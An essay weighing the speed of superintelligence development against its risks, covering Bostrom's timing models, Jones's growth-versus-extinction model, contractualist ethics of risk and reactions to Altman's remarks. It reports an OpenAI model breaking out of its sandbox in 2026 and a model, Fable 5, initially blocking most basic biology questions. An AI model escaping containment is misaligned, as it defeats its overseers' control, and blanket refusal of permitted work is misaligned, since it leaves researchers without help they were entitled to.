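In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the impersonal view and estimates how many potential lives would be lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilization could support ten billion people around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

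Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, he reckons that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

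This reasoning implies that 62 million deaths matter less than a change in risk far too small for anyone to detect, and few people would accept that. But they don't have to accept the exact ratio to agree that losing the whole future is much worse than reaching it late.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes a different objection, that AI systems replacing humanity would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive but not an astronomical loss, because intelligence from Earth could still spread through the universe. This is right only if the lives of those systems would have value. On Bostrom's reckoning, a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing is as wasted as an empty one, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything.

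Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, questions the value of haste in "On the Value of Advancing Progress". He considers what would happen if every discovery from now on came a year early. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, people skip a year at today's level of development and gain a year at the highest level they ever reach, which could be a large gain. But if progress itself causes the end, because someone eventually invents a weapon that kills everyone, the end also comes a year early. Humanity then passes through the same stages but lasts a year less. Since nobody knows which kind of end to expect, the long-run case for bringing progress forward is weak, even if haste does not make any single technology more dangerous.

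None of this helps a patient who will die next year. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about total welfare should always choose safety over speed, but someone who cares about existing people has to weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026) takes up the second question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, as other writers had suggested. The operation might kill her today, but without it she will probably die of the disease before long. She may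 also do well to wait if a better surgeon is on the way.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

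(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If AI raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent. If life after AI were also twice as good, it would be 67 percent.

These thresholds are much less informative than they look, because hardly anyone has to choose between building AI now and never building it. A patient who would accept an operation with a 50 percent risk of dying to avoid certain death would still be foolish to have it on Monday if waiting until Friday would lower the risk to 10 percent.

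### A year's wait, worked through

About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. Let p0 be the chance that AI causes a fatal catastrophe if developers launch it now, and p1 the chance if they launch it a year from now. Suppose that everyone alive at a successful launch gains the same very large benefit, such as centuries of healthy life, and that a catastrophe destroys it. With an immediate launch, an average person gets the benefit with probability 1 − p0. If the launch comes a year later, she has to survive the year, and then the launch has to succeed. Waiting improves her chances if

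(1 − 0.0075) × (1 − p1) > 1 − p0.

If p0 is 10 percent, the right-hand side is 0.9. Dividing 0.9 by 0.9925 gives 0.907, so waiting is better if p1 is below about 9.3 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other starting risks.

| Risk now (p0) | A year's wait pays if the risk falls below | Share of the risk the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 75% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 14% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 7% |
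| 20% | 19.4% | 3% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 0.8% |

If the risk now is below 0.75 percent, waiting a year isn't justified even if it removes all the danger, because more people would die during the wait than a launch now would kill on average. At 10 percent, waiting a year is justified if it removes about a fifteenth of the risk. Someone who believes the risk is this high and still wants to go faster has to believe that another year would reduce it by less than that, perhaps because developers would not spend the year on safety.

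The rule's answer depends on a person's chance of dying in the coming year. If p0 is 10 percent, someone with a 10 percent chance should never want to wait, even if the year would make AI perfectly safe. With the same p0, a healthy 30-year-old with a 0.1 percent chance should want to wait if the risk would fall below 9.9 percent.

The assumption of a very large benefit also does a lot of work. Suppose that AI would add 20 years to the 40 that people have left on average. With p0 at 10 percent, an immediate launch gives each person 0.9 × 60 = 54 years on average. If the launch waits, people first live through an ordinary year. They then have an average of 39 ordinary years ahead of them, and 99.25 percent of them are still alive to collect the extra 20. Waiting gives more years if

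1 + (1 − p1) × (39 + 0.9925 × 20) > 54.

If the benefit is modest, p1 has to be below about 9.94 percent, so a fall of less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough to justify the wait. This is because people who die during the wait miss much less, while a catastrophe still takes away everyone's ordinary remaining years.

Slow drug trials barely change the break-even point, because launching a year later still delays the cures by a year. But if trials and regulators are so overloaded that launching a year earlier brings cures forward by only three months, a quarter as many people die because of the wait, and p1 only has to fall below about 9.8 percent to break even.

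Uncertainty about the benefit has little effect at first. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a safe launch brings 1,400-year lives, and otherwise it does nothing for lifespan. The average gain is still 136 years, and the break-even is about 9.5 percent. If the chance is only one in a hundred, the average gain is under 14 years, and waiting is better even if the risk doesn't fall at all. Relying on the one-in-ten case means letting an enormous but improbable benefit dominate the calculation, as Bostrom did with the stars.

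### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom's main model extends the comparison from one year to any length of wait. It uses five quantities:

- m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
- m1 is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent.
- p0 is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If each year's work removes a fraction s of the remaining risk, r = −ln(1 − s).
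- t is the number of years until launch.

The average number of years that people now alive can expect is then

(1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1.

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second part is the share of people still alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest if developers launch as soon as the remaining risk falls to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). Some of the resulting waits are as follows.

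| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because people gain little by waiting if it achieves almost nothing and needn't wait long if it works very fast. If each year removes 1 percent of the risk, people who want to live as long as possible should accept a launch with a 69 percent chance of killing everyone. If each year removes half, they should wait until the risk falls to about 3 percent. On these assumptions, someone who is pessimistic about alignment research therefore has a reason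 to hurry.

The model's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is about three times the real one. Bostrom chose it because, held constant, it gives people 40 more years on average. But most people die old, so only 0.75 percent of those alive today will die in the next year. This matters a great deal for short delays. With a starting risk of 10 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile at the model's death rate only if the risk falls below 7.7 percent, but at the real rate it only has to fall below 9.3 percent. If 10 percent of the risk is removed each year, putting 0.75 percent into his formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years for a starting risk of 20 percent, and from nothing to almost 5 years for a starting risk of 10 percent. The longer of these waits is somewhat exaggerated, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but the table above still makes haste look considerably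 better than it should.

Bostrom also considers people who value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. Centuries of extra life are worth less to them, so they should usually wait longer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and 1 percent of it is removed each year, their best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching now is best again. Bostrom also finds that people should be more cautious if they would value ten extra years more in a life that would otherwise last 30 years than in one that would otherwise last 1,390.

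Bostrom's most elaborate version separates the time it takes to build AGI from a pause between building and deploying it. He expects safety work to go much faster once researchers have the real system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 percent a year for five years before AGI exists, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent a year for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is about nine months. If developers could skip the first five years, having AGI immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years would be even better. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then take time before deploying it.

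He also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by more than a year and lowers the risk, while in another it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Both are improvements by his measure if developers act on the results.

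The advice to build AGI quickly and then pause before launch depends heavily on two assumptions: that there will be a burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom chose for illustration, and that a catastrophe can happen only at launch. But thieves could steal the system during the pause, or it could escape, as one of OpenAI's models did on a small scale when it broke out of its sandbox in 2026. If having AGI in the laboratory is itself dangerous, it is much safer to wait before building AGI than after.

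### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy, and when he posted the paper on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He also lists many ways in which an attempted pause could backfire. In his post *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's and Amodei's papers "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

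Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised more detailed objections to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom accepted that people have such wishes, but replied that he had covered concern for children and that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch.

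Another critic said that the choice of ethical view decides the answer in advance, because if only existing people matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, humanity should gamble almost everything on AI. Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold this person-affecting view all things considered, but considers it serious and worth working out separately. That is a fair defense of the paper as philosophy, but it also means that nobody should read a 97 percent threshold, or a waiting time from the table, as an answer to what humanity ought to do.

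Several critics complained that the model treats death as the worst outcome, when a small group might use AI to dominate everyone else forever. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97 percent to about 49. One commenter asked why Bostrom had treated longer life without superintelligence as a side calculation, when it is the most obvious alternative. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

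By contrast, his remarks on fairness suggest that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But this holds only if the benefits reach them, since a poor patient who can't afford the new medicine shares the risk of the launch and gets little in return.

### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (working paper 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept to become richer. He supposes that using advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and carries a chance δ of human extinction each year. After T years of use, consumption per person has risen from c0 to c = c0·e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

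To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life. He calls it v(c) and measures it in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. One more year of AI gains g and loses δ × v(c) on average. It is worth continuing until

v(c) = g/δ.

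With g = 10 percent and δ = 1 percent, the ratio is 10. People should therefore keep using AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling no matter how much people consume.

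| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption rises to | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At γ = 1, becoming 55 times richer is worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, people are already close enough to the ceiling that they should stop after four and a half years. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, below today's value of 6, so they should not start. Jones says both values of δ are "completely made up". According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, his results surprised him.

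Poorer people should accept more risk for growth, because extra consumption does more for them. Most people in the world live on less than half of what the average American consumes. At γ = 2, someone who consumes exactly half values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. She would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent to start using AI, compared with 1.7 percent for the average American.

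Longer lives change the result because they don't lose value as quickly as extra goods do when people get richer. Jones says that such gains are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. If someone with 40 years left could have 80, she could accept almost a 50 percent chance of immediate death and still expect to live longer, whatever her γ. Jones finds that even people who are very cautious about gambling for wealth could accept large existential risks from AI if it sharply reduced mortality.

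So people in rich countries have little reason to accept a serious risk of extinction for the sake of prosperity, but they could have a strong reason to accept it for cures. A developer who argues for speed therefore has to rely mainly on the medical benefits, whose size and timing are disputed.

Jones's simple model is better suited to deciding how far to go with AI than how fast. In it, people who stop using AI keep their present consumption forever. If they could instead have the same growth later and more safely, a delay would deprive them of it only for the years in between, which is a much smaller loss. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses that make AI safer. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of pauses. In the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases where it had not been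 before. This correction is a reason to be cautious about basing policy on a single table in this literature.

### Could speed shorten the danger?

Another argument is that faster growth makes humanity safer in the long run. Leopold Aschenbrenner made it in the 2020 paper "Existential Risk and Growth", which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell. In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk rises as the economy grows and falls as people spend more on safety. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. Richer people value their lives more relative to extra consumption, as they do in Jones's model, so they should eventually be willing to spend what safety requires, and faster growth would make this happen sooner.

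Suppose that humanity faces a 0.2 percent chance of extinction every year until it is rich enough to be safe. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 18 percent. If growth is twice as fast and it takes 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. But if the faster growth also doubles the yearly risk to 0.4 percent, the total is again about 18 percent. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, faster growth increases the total risk.

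The argument works best for dangers that persist while humanity remains at a certain stage, such as nuclear war. Building superintelligence is more like a one-time risk. Building it earlier doesn't reduce that risk, and hurrying may increase it. Extra wealth also takes time to produce better safety research, and it won't help if the system arrives before that research is done. The argument does give a reason to want AI sooner if AI could prevent wars and pandemics.

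*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other existential risks a civilization faces while it waits for safer AI. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be rational for humanity. Someone who takes the impersonal view can use the same break-even rule as before, replacing the 0.75 percent who die each year with the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilization. If that chance is 0.1 percent, waiting a year is justified if it lowers a 10 percent AI risk to below 9.9 percent. Binder also found that people who value only their own survival should accept larger risks, which is worrying if a few elderly executives or politicians make the decision.

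### What nobody can measure

The death rate is known, and economists can estimate what people pay to avoid small risks, but the other inputs are much less certain. Nobody has observed the launch of a superintelligence, so there is no data from past launches for estimating p0. The fall from p0 to p1 is even harder to estimate because it depends on research nobody has done yet. With p0 at 10 percent, the decision depends on whether a year's delay would bring the risk below 9.3 percent, and no existing test could detect a difference that small. Even the tests that Bostrom imagines usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

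The size of the benefit is also a guess. Nobody knows whether rejuvenation medicine would work, or whether people would enjoy their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. Any value of γ for consumption levels far above what people have experienced is an extrapolation. No experiment could determine how much weight to give people who don't exist yet.

The models are still useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A person who thinks the risk is 10 percent, expects safety research to remove a tenth of it each year, and cares only about the centuries of life that AI might give people alive today should want to wait a year. If she also cares about future generations, she should want to wait longer. She can consistently favor speed only if she thinks the risk is very small, waiting would hardly reduce it, or the world without AI would be dangerous enough to make waiting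 worse.

### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, an AI professor, writes in "I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast" (*The Atlantic*, June 2026) that she carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Her mother, who also has it, was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45. Surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries a few weeks before the essay appeared, when she was 35. Amodei, who mentored her when she was a student, forecasts a 95 percent fall in cancer deaths, and she would benefit from that as much as almost anyone. She nevertheless finds herself hoping that the next models will disappoint.

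She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, or at least she wouldn't bet her life on it. Her reasons include the limits on experimenting with patients and the fact that scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. She thinks patients like her would lose much less from a year's delay than the simplest version of the break-even rule assumes.

A patient whose cancer has already spread might reasonably choose differently from Pierson, since she can't wait for a safer launch and even a small chance of a cure may be the only one she has. But Pierson's choice shows that people who stand to gain from faster AI may also care about how it affects everyone else. Pierson writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect. Her example of moving too fast is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The company feared that people might use the model to develop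 biological weapons, so it initially blocked most basic biology questions, which made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than the weaker models before it.

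## Who may accept the risks on everyone's behalf?

Unlike Pierson, who can only hope for a slower pace, Sam Altman can help set the pace. On 4 October 2026, Politico published an interview with him in the first edition of Decoded, its newsletter and podcast. Asked how OpenAI's view of AI rules differed from Anthropic's, Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*).

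Sam Altman says the world should accept some bad things from AI, including hacks, scams and misuse. He said he would refuse a deal that ruled all of them out, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI. According to Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things*, he also rejected the idea that a single laboratory in San Francisco should keep the technology and distribute its benefits, calling it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He said people should accept bounded risks that they understand, but not catastrophic ones, including a serious loss of control to AI. Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, adds that Altman had recently told another interviewer that a 10 percent risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had never taken such a risk.

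Few of his critics want a single laboratory in charge, so rejecting that arrangement resolves little of the disagreement. Amodei has proposed outside testing and giving the government power to block releases. Anthropic told Politico that its proposals apply only to frontier models, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, yapay zekanın getireceği riskleri kabul edilmesini savundu*.

Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, asked Altman which bad things he meant. Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?'* quotes Sanders's suggestions: tens of millions of lost jobs, a mass surveillance state, a mental health crisis among children, a global financial crisis, or mass extinction. Mass extinction was an unfair suggestion, since Altman had ruled out catastrophic risks, but the reported remarks don't include his position on the other four. Sanders wants an immediate pause in advanced AI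 and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, objected that Altman shouldn't decide for humanity what it has to accept, according to Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, made the same complaint in International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI*, saying he didn't think Altman "got elected to make that decision for us". These politicians agree that the choice isn't Altman's, but they disagree about what the rules should be. Pritzker had already dismissed Sanders's ban as unachievable, according to Mint's *AI ‘dangerous on level of nuclear weapons’*.

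Altman might partly agree too. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that the right approach is "for people to deeply control the future". When the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked him in September 2025 who decides how ChatGPT should behave, he said that he and his board have the final word and that "the person you should hold accountable is me", according to Fortune. He can be held accountable only if someone has the power to overrule or remove him. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. People outside the company have even less power over him than the board does.

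His distinction between bounded and catastrophic risks is also hard to apply, because one model can pose both. In the interview Sunil describes, Altman said no laboratory has solved alignment. If so, it isn't obvious that anybody understands the risks of training the next model, and at present the developer makes that judgment.

### A good total and the people who lose

Suppose Altman is right about the totals. Imagine that AI is worth $100 a year to each of 100 million users, and that it helps criminals take $50,000 from each of 10,000 pensioners who never use it. The users gain $10 billion, twenty times the $500 million the pensioners lose, but the pensioners are still ruined. Economists sometimes call a change like this an improvement because the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Here $5 from each user would cover the losses, but that doesn't help the pensioners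 unless someone collects the money and pays them.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory around this kind of complaint. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on his own behalf, and small benefits to many people do not add up to outweigh one person's serious objection. In Scanlon's example, an accident has trapped a man named Jones under equipment at a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once, however many millions are watching.

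Read strictly, this would forbid almost everything. Anyone who builds a bridge or runs a delivery service can be nearly sure that, over enough years, it will kill somebody. Scanlon replies that people can demand reasonable precautions, but not that others give up every activity that might hurt them. His reply leaves open how to measure the complaint of someone who faces only a small chance of serious harm.

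In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them, and the government can produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Beforehand, every child has reason to prefer the second, since a tiny risk of death is better than a certainty of a paralysed leg, but afterwards about 1,000 children will have died so that the others could keep the use of a leg.

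Frick judges people's prospects before anyone is harmed, and chooses the second vaccine. If doctors already knew from a genetic test which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, he would choose the first, because those children would have no chance of gaining from the second. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that when someone is certain to suffer a harm, that person's complaint should count in full, because a death is no less bad when we don't know in advance who will die. She has a point, but her rule makes it hard to justify even the second vaccine, which every parent would want.

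Judging by prospects could also justify a lottery that picked 1,000 children for a fatal experiment in order to save the rest, since every child would have excellent odds. Frick rules this out by requiring each stage of a plan to be justifiable when someone carries it out. Once the lottery has picked a child, the doctors would be killing someone who can object. The requirement suits AI because developers keep making decisions after a release. If a company learns in March that its model feeds the delusions of a certain kind of user, it can't defend leaving the model unchanged in April by pointing to the good odds everyone had in January.

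In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can't be absolute or social life would stop. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but all of them get to travel. In 2007, he and Hélène Hermansson turned this approach into questions to ask about any risk, including whether the people exposed share in the benefits, whether they have the relevant information and a part in the decision, and whether the people deciding profit from the danger to others.

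### Fraud, lost jobs and extinction

Altman's position is most convincing for fraud. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, or about $49 per person. If AI doubled those losses, a person who got more than $49 of value from AI each year would still gain on average, and on Frick's view she would have little to complain about. But on Reibetanz's view, the few who lost their savings would have a strong complaint. People who never use AI would also not get the benefit that Hansson requires.

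Compensation would answer much of both complaints. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of bank-transfer scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. If the scammer used an AI model to write the messages, the model's developer pays nothing. A levy on developers could make them contribute without restricting anyone's access to chatbots.

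Lost jobs are different because people can partly predict who will lose them. A translator or a call-center worker faces much worse odds than a plumber, so Frick's defense of an even gamble is weaker here. The translator could not reasonably insist on a veto over any invention that threatened her job, because if all workers had one, nearly everyone would be poorer, including most workers. But she could reject a principle that lets others grow rich from the change while she alone bears the losses. Promises of help may not be enough for her either. The United States set up a program in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022 because Congress did not renew it.

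Extinction would leave nobody to compensate the losers or improve the rules. The dispute over judging people before or after the harm matters less here, because everyone would be a victim. The risk also falls on children and on people in countries with no influence over any AI company, so it fails Hansson's test that people exposed to a risk should share in the decision. Altman says he refuses this kind of risk, but calling 10 percent unacceptable leaves open whether he would accept 1 percent, which for eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the company has kept the risk below either figure.

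### Cars, vaccines and medical trials

People accept some deadly technologies. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, and hardly anyone wants to ban cars. Vaccines and drug trials occasionally kill people too. But each comes with arrangements that make the danger easier to justify.

| | Who agrees to the risk? | Who must approve it? | Who pays the injured? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
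| Cars | Drivers and passengers; pedestrians have only their vote | Governments license drivers and set vehicle standards | In most countries, compulsory insurance | Courts ban drivers; regulators order recalls |
| Vaccines | The patient or a parent, though some schools require them | A drug regulator, after trials | In the US and some other countries, a special fund | The regulator |
| Medical trials | Each participant, who may leave at any time | An ethics committee and usually a regulator | In many countries, the sponsor's insurance; US federal law does not require it | The sponsor or regulator, often on a monitoring committee's advice |
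| Frontier AI | Users accept terms of service; nobody asks bystanders | In the US, no federal body | Whoever a court finds liable | Mostly the developer |

Cars can be acceptable without each pedestrian's consent because pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, receive insurance payments when drivers hit them, and can vote for lower speed limits. Frontier AI could meet the same standard without everyone's individual consent, but at present it mostly doesn't. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* describes the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 as voluntary and nonbinding. Liability is also unsettled. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Illinois lawmakers were still arguing in April 2026 over who should pay for an AI catastrophe, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both involved in the dispute.

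Vaccines show how a stopping rule can both prevent harm and cause it. American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea, in August 1998. Within a year, doctors had reported cases of a dangerous bowel blockage. Health officials suspended the vaccine's use, and the maker withdrew it. The extra risk of a blockage was roughly one in 10,000. Withdrawing the vaccine was sensible in the United States, where the virus killed few children. But worldwide the virus was killing around half a million children a year, and replacement vaccines did not arrive until 2006. Stopping something can lead to deaths, so whoever has the power to stop it has to consider the people waiting for it as well as the people it might hurt.

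Medical trials are the closest comparison for a technology that nobody fully understands, and they are also the comparison in which AI does worst. A trial participant knows she is in an experiment, and her doctors have told her the known dangers. She can also leave the trial, whereas nobody can leave a world that contains a dangerous AI system.

Defenders of fast release can fairly point out that cars spread before most of these protections existed, and that society developed them by learning from crashes. Altman seems to expect the same of AI, since he speaks of bad things happening "as society figures out the resilience". This approach is reasonable for scams, but it works only as long as each accident leaves people able to learn from it.

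### What the public wants

Surveys can show whether the public shares Altman's view of the trade, though they can't supply consent. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10 percent were more excited. But Pew asked about feelings, and a worried person might still want faster progress.

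Gallup came closer to asking about speed. In April and May 2025 it asked a little over 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The wording probably raised support for the rules a little, since few people oppose data security, but not enough to explain the 71-point gap.

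The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. A combined 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, and it chose the survey questions.

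None of these three questions included what people might lose by waiting. Someone who wants safety rules in general might answer differently if those rules would delay a cancer drug by two years. The surveys also cover only one country and predate the hacks of 2026. Even so, nothing in them suggests that most Americans would accept Altman's bargain. He has conceded that the industry has "not done a very good job" of explaining AI's benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’*. In the same interview, he called some public skepticism of rapid change healthy.

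He could point to behavior instead of opinions. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and most of them presumably find it worth the risk. But using an existing product doesn't mean agreeing to whatever the company builds next, and their choice does not bind people who don't use ChatGPT.

The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which appeared on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The early signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. More than 100,000 people signed later. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis were not among the first signatories, though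 all three had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports.

The 2025 Statement treats public buy-in as a separate condition from safety, so even a safe superintelligence would have to wait for it. That fits Hansson's demand for a share in the decision, but the Statement does not define buy-in. A poll, an act of Congress and a vote at the United Nations could give different answers, and a majority in rich countries might refuse a technology that sick people in poor countries badly want.

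### The people who are waiting

The best reply to the demand for consent is that building AI fast and delaying it both put people in danger without their agreement, since nobody asks the sick whether they consent to a delay. Scanlon's theory supports this reply more than one might expect.

Suppose that launching a very beneficial superintelligence now carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and that waiting a year would lower the risk to 9 percent. For a healthy 30-year-old with a 0.1 percent chance of dying that year, waiting would raise her chance of living to see a successful launch from 90 percent to 90.9. For a seriously ill man with a 10 percent chance of dying that year, it would lower the chance from 90 percent to 81.9. He would lose more by waiting than she would by launching now, so if only the strongest individual complaint counts, the launch should go ahead at once. Counting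 total deaths favors waiting, since lowering the risk by one point prevents about 80 million deaths on average, while about 62 million people die in an ordinary year. Critics of haste who appeal to individual complaints rather than the total may therefore be rejecting the measure that supports their position.

The ill man's case is weaker than these numbers make it look. They are based on him getting his cure on the day of the launch, though drug trials might take longer than he has. They also leave out any moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. And his request would put other people in danger, unlike most patients' demands for faster medicine. In October 1988, for example, AIDS activists besieged the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand earlier access to experimental drugs, but they were mainly asking to risk their own lives. Regulators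 then opened quicker routes to treatment, and activists won seats on committees that planned trials.

Their example suggests that patients can claim a say in decisions about AI, but not a veto over everyone else's safety. Neither speed nor delay can get unanimous consent, so someone has to decide without it. An elected government has a better claim to do so than a company, because it has to answer both to people waiting for cures and to people who are afraid. Governments can decide badly, and the American government answers to a small share of those at risk. These are good reasons to want international agreement as well, but they don't justify leaving the decision to a company.

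### Money and testimony

Several critics say that Altman accepts bad things because he profits from them. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a prominent AI skeptic, summed up Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful", as Sunil reports. Current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation, and Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in 2026, according to CBS News. The criticism is harder to apply to Altman himself, who told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI. But a chief executive can want power, fame and victory over rivals as much as money.

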